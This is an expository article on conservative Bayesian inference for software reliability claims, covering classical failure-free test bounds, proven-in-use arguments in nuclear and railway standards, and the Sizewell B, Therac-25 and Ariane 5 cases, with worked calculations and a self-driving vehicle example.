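# Conservative Bayesian reliability claims for software moved to a new operating environment

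## What failure-free operation shows about software in one environment

Software reliability assessment is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often a program will fail in use. It matters most where a failure can kill people, as in reactor shutdown, railway signalling or flight control. The evidence includes how engineers built and checked the program, and how many hours it has run or test cases it has completed without failure.

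A finite record of failure-free operation can support the claim that a program's chance of failure is probably below some figure, but it cannot prove that the program will never fail. The strength of this claim depends partly on the assessor's prior beliefs, which few assessors can fully express in numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), a method from nuclear and railway safety assessment, uses only a few stated beliefs and gives the least favourable result consistent with them. Assessment is harder when the program moves to a new environment, because the old record comes from conditions that no longer hold. This happens when a utility fits a protection system at a second plant, or when a company releases an AI model to the public after its own trials. Engineers who call such a product "proven in use" need a way to work out how much of the record still counts. This section starts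 with the simpler case, in which the conditions stay the same.

### Demands, profiles and systematic failure

A reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down, or "trip" it, on the rare occasions when temperature, pressure or neutron flux leaves the safe range. Each of these occasions is called a demand. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from a given environment. For systems that operate continuously, such as flight controls, engineers use a failure rate per hour instead.

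"At random" means according to the operational profile, which gives the relative frequency of each kind of demand in that environment. In *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, Kuball (2024), of the British nuclear operator EDF Energy, gives a small profile for relays that protect the motors of a reactor's gas circulators. In each of four operating sequences, including start-up and normal running, four protective functions have a weight of 0.25 each.

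A program can have a probability of failure even though code does not wear out as a valve does. Engineers call software failures systematic: a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recalls software experts who concluded from this that "reliability" was meaningless for programs. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains why they were mistaken. The fault is deterministic, but users care about the sequence of failures, which is uncertain because nobody knows beforehand which inputs trigger a fault or when one will next arrive.

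In one of Kuball's cases, for example, a device had to raise an alarm when a strain reading changed by more than 60 units over 7 seconds. When testers fed it randomly varied ramps, it failed to do so on some that were only just steep enough to require an alarm, because an undocumented feature rounded its time setting down to the nearest five seconds. Had nobody noticed, the fault's contribution to the pfd would have been the share of real demands that fell in that narrow band. That share depends on the plant and can't be determined by reading the code.

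The usual statistical model of software operating in one environment is the Bernoulli model, which also describes tosses of a biased coin. Each demand is drawn independently from the operational profile and has the same probability q of being an input that makes the program fail. This probability stays constant because neither the program nor the profile changes. The probability of N consecutive demands without a failure is then (1 − q)^N.

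### The classical bound and the Sizewell B tests

Suppose the system has met N demands and failed on none. If q were large, a clean run of that length would have been unlikely. So the classical statistician picks a small probability α and rules out every q for which the clean run had a probability below α. The largest q left standing is the upper confidence bound, at confidence 1 − α, and it satisfies

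(1 − q)^N = α, which gives N = ln α / ln(1 − q) ≈ ln(1/α) / q.

For a bound of 10^-3 at 99% confidence, α = 0.01, and dividing ln 0.01 = −4.6052 by ln 0.999 = −0.0010005 gives 4,603 demands after rounding up. The approximation is about 4.6/q demands for 99% confidence and about 3/q for 95%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about half as many demands again, while making the pfd bound ten times stricter takes ten times as many. At 99% confidence, a bound of 10^-4 takes about 46,000 demands and a bound of 10^-2 takes 459. Kuball reports a claim at the 10^-2 level for the motor relays, where the testing cost roughly £50,000 to £70,000.

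The best-known application is at Sizewell B, a British nuclear station licensed in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code and is backed up by a much simpler hard-wired system. The original requirement for the software was a pfd no worse than 10^-4. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and a review of the wider plant then found that 10^-3 was sufficient, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the hard-wired system. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the quality of the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. The software was also tested intensively, but Littlewood notes that the tests did not statistically represent operational demands, so nobody could compute a pfd from them.

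Representative tests followed licensing. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports 5,000 simulated demands, run to support the claim of a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10^-3. (A sentence by Littlewood can be read as giving 46,000, but 5,000 fits the claim.) A system with a pfd of 10^-3 would pass all 5,000 with probability 0.999^5000, or 0.0067, so a run without failures gives 99.3% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 10^-3. At 99% confidence, the upper bound is 9.2 × 10^-4. A system with a pfd of 10^-4, the abandoned requirement, would pass all 5,000 about 61% of the time, so the same result gives only 39% confidence that the requirement is met.

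British regulators have since asked for more. For the protection system of the UK EPR, the reactor design chosen for Hinkley Point C, EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the equipment itself. In *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* (2011), the Office for Nuclear Regulation still expected 50,000. EDF's 2017 plans included 50,000 tests on the final software release, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If none fails, that is a few thousand more tests than are needed to support 10^-4 at 99% confidence.

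### What the tests have to be like

These figures hold only under conditions that Bishop and Povyakalo take from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The tests must have the same distribution as demands in real operation and be independent of one another with respect to the cause of a failure. An adequate mechanism must detect any failure. There must be more than 100 tests, all without failure.

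Independence between demands is easy to justify for a protection system, because operators normally reset it after a trip and the software starts each time from the same state. This reasoning does not apply to a program that carries information over from one demand to the next, so later demands may not resemble the first.

Detecting failures requires an oracle, a means of telling whether each response was correct. This is simple for a reactor trip, because every simulated incident should end in a trip. The controller of a pressure relief valve, another of Kuball's cases, was harder to check, and the testers compared its behaviour with that of a model controller and of the obsolete unit it was to replace. If an oracle catches only half of all failures, a run with no detected failures bounds only the probability of detectable failures, so the bound on the pfd is twice as large as it would be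 with a perfect oracle.

The distribution is the hardest condition to meet. In *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) pointed out that test inputs must be ones the plant could have produced and must occur as often as they would in operation. To achieve this, they randomised an existing non-random model of a plant. Kuball distinguishes such statistical testing from "enhanced functional testing", in which engineers choose scenarios that worry them. Functional testing of this kind can expose faults and settle particular doubts, but it doesn't give a pfd because nobody has linked the scenarios to their frequencies.

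When software fails and the fault is repaired, the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and restart the count of failure-free operation from zero. Littlewood objects to continuing the earlier count because a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program becomes, and the earlier record gives no evidence about that. Kuball's colleagues did much the same with the strain detector. They changed its configuration to allow for the rounding, ran a fresh set of tests and saw no failures. The British regulator's insistence on testing the final version of the software fits this reasoning.

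An assessor is rarely certain that all these conditions hold. Bishop and colleagues observe that this doubt must reduce confidence below the calculated 99%, and that the size of the reduction is generally left to expert judgement.

### Even odds

That 99% means that a system with a pfd of exactly 10^-3 would pass the tests only one time in a hundred. It is not the probability that this particular system's pfd is below 10^-3. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution over possible pfds and reweights each value q by (1 − q)^N. With a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the posterior probability that the pfd exceeds q is (1 − q)^(N+1). The assessor then needs 4,602 demands, the figure Bishop and colleagues give, instead of the 4,603 required by the classical bound. Other priors can give quite different answers.

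Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used the Bayesian form to find out how far testing can go. Their program runs continuously and fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). To represent an observer with no useful prior knowledge, they gave every rate the same weight. After t0 hours without a failure, the posterior density of λ is t0·e^(−λt0), and averaging the survival chance over that density gives

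R(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t0·e^(−λt0) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t).

When t = t0, the probability of failure-free operation is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. For that probability to be 90%, the future period can be only one ninth as long as the period already observed.

For civil transport aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, by a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about one chance in ten of at least one such failure over 30 years. But an observer without prior beliefs would have to see the software run for 10^9 hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give it even odds of surviving another 10^9 hours. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than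 a century.

Engineers know something about how they built the program, so the flat prior is rather unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini admit. They therefore tried informed priors on a milder problem, in which the required median time to failure is 10^6 hours and the test lasts 10^3 hours. In one of their examples, the observer finishes the test with a probability of 0.5 that the program will survive 10^6 hours, but had already put that probability at 0.458 before the test. The thousand failure-free hours raised it by only about four percentage points, so nearly all of the observer's final confidence came from the prior.

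Besides testing, a development method's track record offers some support for so strong a prior, but not much. Starting from ignorance, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, which is 6/7 after five successes in five projects. Littlewood and Strigini thought that formal proof and combinations of evidence would help somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. Their limit applies to what anyone can demonstrate before a system goes into service. Some programs probably are that reliable, and decades of use may show it. An alternative, which they credit to the British nuclear industry, is to design the plant so that its safety never depends on a software pfd better than 10^-4.

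### The same program in another environment

The even-odds result holds only if the test resembles the use, a condition that Littlewood and Strigini set aside for the sake of argument. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and that operating systems, for instance, differ greatly in reliability from one site to another. In 1993 they saw no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

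The arithmetic behind the difference is short. Sort the possible demands into classes that do not overlap, such as the kinds of incident a reactor can suffer, and let q_i be the pfd within class i. Bishop and Povyakalo write the pfd of the whole system as the weighted average

pfd = Σ (share of class i × q_i).

A is the environment that supplied the evidence, and B is the one where the system will operate. Their class shares are a_i and b_i, so X_A = Σ a_i·q_i and X_B = Σ b_i·q_i. The q_i are the same in both sums, provided the classes are narrow enough that the demands within each class are alike in A and B.

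In an example with invented numbers, the strain detector fails on every ramp in the narrow band near the threshold and on no others. If one demand in 10,000 at plant A falls in that band, then X_A = 10^-4, a tenth of the required bound of 10^-3, and the device has about a 61% chance of passing 5,000 representative tests with the fault undiscovered. At plant B, where strain builds up more slowly, one demand in 50 falls in the band. X_B is therefore 0.02, which is 200 times X_A and 20 times the required bound, although the device and its settings are the same.

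## When past use counts as evidence in nuclear and railway assessment

A utility that wants to fit the strain detector at plant B can point to its clean record at plant A. This is a proven-in-use argument, which holds that a system is acceptable because of its record in earlier operation. According to *Proven in Use* (2023), a guide from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, the argument is likely to attract users who must supply safety information on components already in service, users replacing old equipment, and designers who cannot find a device assessed against IEC 61508. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) notes that the argument also comes up when a company wants to use a product at a higher level of integrity than its certificate covers.

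Past use counts as evidence only if the product is the same one that was used before, it ran for long enough, and its users noticed and recorded its failures. The earlier conditions of use must also match the new ones, and this requirement causes most of the difficulties.

### Two related arguments

Railway engineers also argue that a changed system is "globally at least equivalent" to the one it replaces. Here the system changes and the environment usually stays the same. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite French railway law as an example and compare it with the American rule that a new medical device may take a simplified route to approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. EN 50126, the European railway standard on reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, lists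 the principle as one example of how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. "Globally" refers to the total risk, so one hazard may grow if others shrink by enough. Because the argument only compares the two systems, it does not produce a pfd if nobody knows how safe the old one was.

European Union law combines this comparison with evidence that a system is proven in use. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs railway risk assessment, a company may compare a new system with a "reference system". The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval, and have similar functions, interfaces and operational conditions to the new system. Its record shows that it was safe enough, and the similarity is supposed to justify applying that finding to the new system.

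In stress testing, the system stays the same and the testers deliberately make environment A harder than B. Suppose that fast transients make up 10% of demands in B and have a pfd of 10^-3, while slow transients make up the rest and have a pfd of 10^-5. If the testers use equal numbers of each, then

X_A = 0.5 × 10^-3 + 0.5 × 10^-5 = 5.05 × 10^-4

X_B = 0.1 × 10^-3 + 0.9 × 10^-5 = 1.09 × 10^-4.

Any bound that the tests establish for A then also holds for B, with a margin. But the testers have to know which demands the software is more likely to fail on. If the slow transients actually had the pfd of 10^-3, X_A would be unchanged and X_B would be 9.01 × 10^-4, nearly twice X_A.

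Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, treat all these as variants of a single argument. In each, someone has evidence about situation A and a separate reason to believe that situation B is no worse. That belief can be expressed mathematically.

### What the standards ask for

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 means fewer than 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. An annex to part 7 contains "initial guidelines" for statistically evaluating pre-developed software from its operating experience (quoted in Ladkin, 2016, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*).

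The annex includes a table of the minimum evidence for each level, and Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* works through its figures for 95% confidence. They come from the same reasoning as the classical bound, applied to a constant failure rate λ. Setting the chance of surviving t hours, e^(−λt), equal to 0.05 gives

t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

SIL 1, with λ = 10^-5, requires 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. SIL 4 requires 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would reach this in under three and a half years, so mass-produced devices can use this route, but a protection system built for one plant cannot.

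Accounts of the standard differ on how closely the old use must match the new. According to Salako and colleagues, the evidence must concern an identical system under identical conditions of use, and the good behaviour of a slightly different version does not count. The wording that Omron, a maker of automation equipment, reproduces from part 2 is less strict. The earlier conditions must be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones, and the applicant must cover any difference by analysis and testing. This wording leaves some room for judgement but gives no measure of closeness.

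Even the phrase "the same system" can be hard to apply. RVS, a computer networks group at the University of Bielefeld, describes a device whose maker can no longer buy one of its 8-bit chips and has to use a "backwards-compatible" 16-bit replacement. The chip manufacturer supplies extensive verification and test data to show that the new chip handles the old instructions exactly as before. The device's record starts again from zero on the strict reading, while on the softer one, how much of the record still counts depends on how far the assessor trusts the chip manufacturer's data.

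A separate specification (IEC, 2016) sets out how to claim that pre-existing software is proven in use. It covers only safety functions at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

The corresponding railway standard is EN 50129, which covers electronic systems for signalling. According to Schäbe and Braband, its 2003 edition recommends, for SIL 3 and SIL 4, one million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, together with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. They note that the standard does not explain these figures. A million hours without a dangerous failure gives an upper bound on the dangerous failure rate of 3 × 10^-6 per hour at 95% confidence, which is only within the range for SIL 1. The record would have to be 30 times as long for SIL 3 and 300 times as long for SIL 4. The million hours can therefore only supplement other evidence, such as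 the safety analysis.

### The railway statistics

Schäbe works for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland and Braband for Siemens. They wanted to justify the constant failure rate under more general assumptions because earlier models had led to very restrictive requirements.

They begin with a program that has no internal source of randomness. Its latest output depends on every input it has received so far:

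output = F(E_n, E_(n−1), …, E_1).

For each possible history of inputs, a program's output is either correct or incorrect, and a well-tested program gives incorrect output for only a very small share of these histories. The inputs come from outside the program and vary unpredictably, so the running program occasionally receives a history that it handles wrongly.

Each fault i produces its own stream of failures. X_i(t) is the number of failures from fault i up to time t, and X(t) = Σ X_i(t) is the total. Grigelionis showed in 1963 that the sum of many independent streams approaches a Poisson process if each stream is sparse enough, and the individual streams may follow almost any pattern. Failures then arrive at a constant average rate λ with exponentially distributed gaps between them, as e^(−λt) assumes.

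The theorem requires that events outside the program trigger its faults at random, that each fault be rare and independent of the others, and that the system restart after a failure. The triggering process must also be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. This last condition makes λ specific to an environment. Schäbe and Braband have shown why an assessor may use a single rate for a complicated program in steady use, but the theorem does not connect the rate in one environment with the rate in another. They accept this, and call independence and stationarity the more restrictive requirements.

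Their practical rules follow from the model. The components must work in similar environments that are typical of the intended use. Users must be able to observe every failure, and must record all failures, operating time and periods out of service. A component with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component. As they point out, these are the ordinary requirements for a good statistical sample, although few operators keep such complete records.

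Schäbe and Braband apply the proven-in-use rules to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the eleven units in use gave about 100,000 treatments, assuming 20 unit-years of operation, 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day. They also assume that half of these treatments came before the first incident in June 1985, and they count each treatment as an hour. On the day before that incident, the machine therefore had about 50,000 hours without a known failure. This is a sixth of what SIL 1, the lowest level, requires, so a proven-in-use claim would have failed.

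One of the machine's two reported software faults also shows that the operating environment can change even when the equipment stays in place. The fault appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. As they got faster, the share of demands that could trigger the fault rose from roughly zero. The early record came from slower typists, so it was a poor guide to later use.

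### What nuclear regulators accept

Nuclear regulators give less weight to past operation. Under *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), British inspectors should judge software mainly by the quality of its development and by independent checks of the finished product, with numerical evidence in support. The lowest justifiable probability of failure on demand for a single computer-based safety system is 10^-4, the figure that Sizewell B's owners once hoped to claim. Under one of ONR's general principles, a reliability claim should take into account "experience relevant to its proposed environment".

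The guide is more specific about commercial "smart" devices, such as sensors and relays with a built-in microprocessor. Their makers sell them to many industries, so they often have a long history of use. For all three safety classes, the guide lists data on prior use from reputable sources as suggested evidence, along with commissioning tests, maintenance records and failure analysis of the hardware. Some licensees assess a device once for use in many places. ONR accepts this if they identify any operational profiles in which the device should not be used, but says that a particular application may still need further tests. *COTS computer-based devices* (Rousse, 2025) calls the qualification of off-the-shelf devices an ongoing challenge for British nuclear licensees.

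The international position is stricter, at least in part. Eleven regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries wrote the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), in which "shall" marks a requirement that all of them support. Under its chapter on operating experience, a licensee may seek credit for earlier installations only if the functions and input profiles are "demonstrably the same", including data ranges and arrival rates. Even then, the experience counts only as additional testing, not as evidence that the design is good. Experience from outside safety applications generally earns no credit unless it meets very stringent conditions.

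The task force admits that requiring this kind of equivalence is a significant restriction in practice. Engineers have traditionally recorded what a system did only when something went wrong, so the records may not show which conditions it handled correctly. Protection systems pose a further problem because they face few demands.

The chapter on pre-existing software is less absolute. It warns that a new application may run parts of the program that earlier users never executed, but where the operational profiles differ, it requires only that the licensee account for the deviation "in the way the evidence is used". A licensee could satisfy both chapters by discarding the old record whenever the profiles differ, though the second seems to call for something between discarding the record and using it unchanged. The task force revised both chapters for the 2026 edition but provided no method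 for making this adjustment. It also states that its positions apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning, which operators are considering for nuclear plants.

### Ariane 5

The best-known case for strict rules is the first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference systems, two identical units that measure the rocket's attitude and movement. Their software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

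The fault was in a function that aligns the measuring platform before launch and has no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if a late hold stopped the countdown, they could resume without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need this, but its designers kept the feature to give both rockets common software. The Board presumed they thought it unwise to change something that worked on Ariane 4.

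The function calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the platform senses. The program then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit.

Seven variables carried this risk. The programmers had protected four of them and left three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had judged these three to be physically limited or to have a large margin of safety, which was true on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, the conversion of horizontal bias failed and caused an error, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup, which ran the same software on the same inputs, had shut down one data cycle earlier. The main computer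 then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Most premises of a proven-in-use argument held fairly well here. The software was the same in the respects that mattered, and nobody had overlooked a series of earlier failures. But the record was short. Schäbe and Braband count 116 Ariane 4 missions in which the component worked without error. If each mission is one demand, this supports a pfd bound no lower than about 2.5% at 95% confidence. Their count runs to 2003, so the record available in 1996 was even shorter.

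The premise about conditions of use failed, so a longer record would not have helped. Flights on which the horizontal bias exceeds 32,767 while the function is running can be treated as one class of demand. The program fails on every such flight, so the pfd within the class, q_i, is 1. On Ariane 4 the class share, a_i, was zero, so the class contributed nothing to X_A and no number of Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the fault. On Ariane 5's planned trajectory the class share, b_i, was close to 1, and so was X_B.

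The two environments were alike when described loosely, since both rockets carried satellites into orbit and the platform had the same job on each. The difference is visible only in the range of one internal variable. This is a good reason for the nuclear task force to insist on comparing data ranges and rates, and to be wary of phrases like "sufficiently close" when nobody has specified in what respect.

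A strict rule about past use works only if somebody describes the new environment. The Ariane 5 inquiry board found that the project's partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system. The specification therefore lacked half of the information needed to compare the two operational profiles. In the system-level tests, engineers used simulated outputs instead of the real units. Simulations after the accident reproduced the failure.

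### How much of the old record to keep

Salako and colleagues think it too "Draconian" to reject all evidence after a small change in the system or its use. They accept that the old and new demands are no longer samples of the same process, so an assessor cannot simply add them together. They also accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but consider this rare. In their view, the change makes the old record only slightly less relevant. Ignoring that record does the most harm when the required reliability is very high, because the direct evidence is then nearly always insufficient.

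An example from Salako and colleagues suggests that the strict rule discards useful evidence. An industrial controller, developed for non-critical work, has run for a long time in environment A and proved very reliable. Environment B presents fewer of the input sequences known to cause problems for products of this type, and no other user has reported the controller to be especially unreliable. It would be odd to treat this device as if it had no operating history. Yet Salako and colleagues still allow a small but non-negligible probability that it will be less reliable in B, possibly much less.

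Popov (2013), in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, argues that unless software is free of design faults, a good record elsewhere guarantees nothing about a new environment, but it can support an assessor's prior expectation that the software will be reliable there. Littlewood and colleagues are more cautious about how often this will apply. They point out that similarity is hard to demonstrate for software, and that a manufacturer's evidence from control systems in other industries may come from uses that differ in important ways from the intended one.

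The argument for keeping the evidence is persuasive, but it depends on how rare the bad changes are, and a regulator who has to prevent even one severe accident can't ignore them just because they are rare. The argument also doesn't establish how much less the old record should count. The obvious answer is a fixed discount. Suppose a device has met 46,000 demands in environment A without failure, enough to support a pfd bound of 10^-4 at 99% confidence. If each counts as half a demand, the total falls to 23,000 and the bound rises to 2 × 10^-4.

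That discount is safe only if X_B is at most twice X_A. For the strain detector, X_B was 200 times X_A, so the assessor would have to count the 46,000 demands as 230, which supports a bound of only 0.02. No discount would have been large enough for Ariane 5, though even a factor of two may be too large for the industrial controller. A defensible discount therefore has to be based on what the assessor knows about the particular move from A to B, such as how the mix of demands changes or why B should be no harder than A.

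## Conservative Bayesian inference in an unchanged environment

An assessor can use knowledge about a particular move, or about how well engineers built the system, as a prior belief in the calculation. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets the assessor do this without specifying a complete prior distribution. The method is easiest to follow when the system stays in one environment, because its whole record then counts as evidence.

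### Why the prior matters so much

A failure-free record can rule out high pfds but barely distinguishes between low ones. A program with a pfd of 10^-3 would pass 10,000 demands only about once in 22,000 attempts, so a failure-free run of that length practically excludes it. A program with a pfd of 10^-6 would pass 99% of the time, and one with a pfd of 10^-9 almost always. The relative probabilities of the last two therefore stay almost exactly as they were in the prior.

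*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses three priors that show how much the choice of prior matters. All three are Beta distributions with parameters α and β. The mean pfd is α/(α + β), and n failure-free demands change it to α/(α + β + n). With parameters of (2, 20,000), (1, 10,000) and (0.1, 1,000), the three priors have almost the same mean, 10^-4. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the means are 6.7 × 10^-5, 5.0 × 10^-5 and 9.1 × 10^-6. An assessor with the third prior now expects a pfd about seven times lower than an assessor with the first, although they started from almost the same mean and saw the same record.

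It is hard to imagine engineering evidence that would favour an α of 0.1 over an α of 2. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that an assessor who picks a prior distribution because it is plausible or mathematically convenient assumes more than they know. These extra assumptions may do no harm when the data outweigh the prior, but they can determine the conclusion when there are few or no failures.

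Some priors that look cautious lead to optimistic predictions. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider an assessor who gives a program some chance of having no faults and, if it has any, treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A faulty program then has an average pfd of 0.5, which seems very pessimistic. But if the chance of no faults is 50% and the program passes 1,000 demands, this prior gives a 99.95% probability that it will pass another 1,000.

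The optimism comes from the shape of the curve, which gives a faulty program only one chance in a thousand of having a pfd below 0.001. The tests would therefore have exposed nearly every faulty program. But an assessor who knows only that the chance of no faults is 50% cannot exclude a faulty program with a pfd of about 0.0009, which could easily pass 1,000 demands and fail in the next 1,000. If a faulty program has that pfd, the probability of passing the next 1,000 demands is 83%, so the chance of a failure is 17%. Under the supposedly neutral prior, the calculated chance is only 0.05%.

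### From partial beliefs to a worst case

In CBI, the assessor first states only the beliefs that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 10^-4. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The analyst considers all of them, updates each with the operating record by Bayes' theorem, and reports the least favourable result. A prior that gives this result is called a worst-case prior. Nobody has to believe this prior, because it is used only to show how bad the conclusion could be without contradicting the assessor's stated beliefs.

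Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 to find out whether a kind of reasoning they had seen during the assessment of Sizewell B could ever be justified. People were reasonably confident that the software's pfd was better than 10^-4, so they claimed only 10^-3 and treated that figure as certain in the safety case for the whole plant.

They start with a single belief, that the pfd is at or below ε with probability θ. The quantity of interest is the chance of failure on the next demand, which is the mean of the assessor's distribution. Before any testing, the worst-case prior puts probability θ at ε and the remaining 1 − θ at a pfd of 1. The mean is then

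θε + (1 − θ).

The claim includes the full doubt, 1 − θ. To claim 10^-3 based on a belief in 10^-4, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in that belief, which is probably more than anyone at Sizewell could have defended.

A little failure-free testing greatly reduces the worst-case mean pfd, because one success rules out a pfd of 1. The worst-case prior still has two points, but the second moves to a pfd low enough that the software could plausibly have passed the tests and high enough to raise the mean. For an assessor who is 99% confident that the pfd is no higher than 5 × 10^-4, the worst-case mean falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands.

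Statisticians had already studied such problems in robust Bayesian analysis, which examines how much a conclusion can change when the prior or the statistical model changes. According to Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, robust Bayesian analysts calculate the highest and lowest posterior values that a set of priors allows, and a small gap between the two shows that the missing detail does not matter. A CBI analyst checks only whether the least favourable value is still acceptable. As the assessor states their beliefs in more detail, the CBI result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

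### Confidence in a required bound

Regulators usually want confidence that the pfd does not exceed some required bound, p. Zhao and colleagues derive the worst case for this measure. The developers aimed at a stricter figure, the engineering goal ε, and the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it is θ:

P(X ≤ ε) = θ, with ε < p.

After n failure-free demands, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each pfd x by (1 − x)^n. Let G be the total resulting weight of the pfds at or below p, and H the total for those above p. The posterior confidence is G/(G + H), so the worst-case prior makes G as small and H as large as the stated belief permits.

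The belief fixes a probability of θ somewhere between 0 and ε. Since (1 − x)^n falls as x rises, this probability contributes least to G when all of it sits at ε. The other 1 − θ must lie above ε. Any of it between ε and p would add to G, so the worst-case prior puts all of it above p. There it contributes most to H when it is as close to p as possible, because a program that only just misses the bound has the best chance of passing the tests. (Strictly, the second point is a limit that permitted priors can approach.) The lowest posterior confidence is therefore

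P(X ≤ p | n failure-free demands) = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The formula is easier to read as odds. The prior odds are θ/(1 − θ), and each failure-free demand multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which is only slightly more than 1. To reach a posterior confidence of c, the assessor needs

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)] ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

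Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving vehicles, with each mile as a demand and a fatal accident as a failure. The required bound is the 2013 fatality rate for human drivers in the United States, p = 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile. The engineering goal is a hundred times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10^-10, and the target confidence is 95%. With θ = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19/9) = 0.747, and dividing it by p − ε = 1.079 × 10^-8 gives 69 million miles without a fatality. With θ = 0.1, the logarithm is ln(171) = 5.14, which gives 476 million miles.

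The classical calculation, which the RAND Corporation used in an earlier study, gives ln(20)/p, or 275 million miles. CBI therefore requires a quarter of the classical mileage if the assessor is confident and nearly twice the classical mileage if the assessor is doubtful. The two methods require the same mileage when θ is just under one half.

The saving at θ = 0.9 comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor with θ = 0.9 is at least 90% confident in the bound before the first mile, and the 69 million miles without a fatality raise this to 95%. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete that distance without a fatality 47% of the time, so the test is not very demanding. If θ should have been 0.8, the same record supports only 89% confidence, and reaching 95% takes 144 million miles. With θ at 0.95 or above, the formula requires no driving.

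The choice of θ matters less for the 5,000 tests at Sizewell B than for the 69 million miles. With a required bound of 10^-3 and ε set to 10^-4, the original requirement, an assessor who was 50% confident before the tests that the requirement was met could claim 98.9% confidence in the bound afterwards, close to the classical 99.3%. An assessor who was only 10% confident could still claim 91%. This is because the tests multiply the prior odds by 90, while the 69 million miles multiply them by just over two.

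### Stricter bounds and other measures

No record, however long, can support a bound stricter than ε from this one belief. The belief specifies how much probability lies between 0 and ε, but not where in that range it lies. For any bound below ε, one of the permitted priors therefore puts all of its probability above that bound. Under that prior, confidence in the bound starts at zero and stays there, because updating only multiplies it by a weight.

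Supporting a bound p only slightly looser than ε takes a great deal of failure-free operation, because the required amount has p − ε in its denominator. In the vehicle example with θ = 0.9, CBI needs more miles than the classical method when p exceeds ε by less than about a third. Bishop and colleagues think this is too conservative for a real expert, who would eventually take a very long clean record as evidence of a very low pfd. Adding a second belief about a stricter figure would help, but they doubt that experts can put a reliable number on so small a probability.

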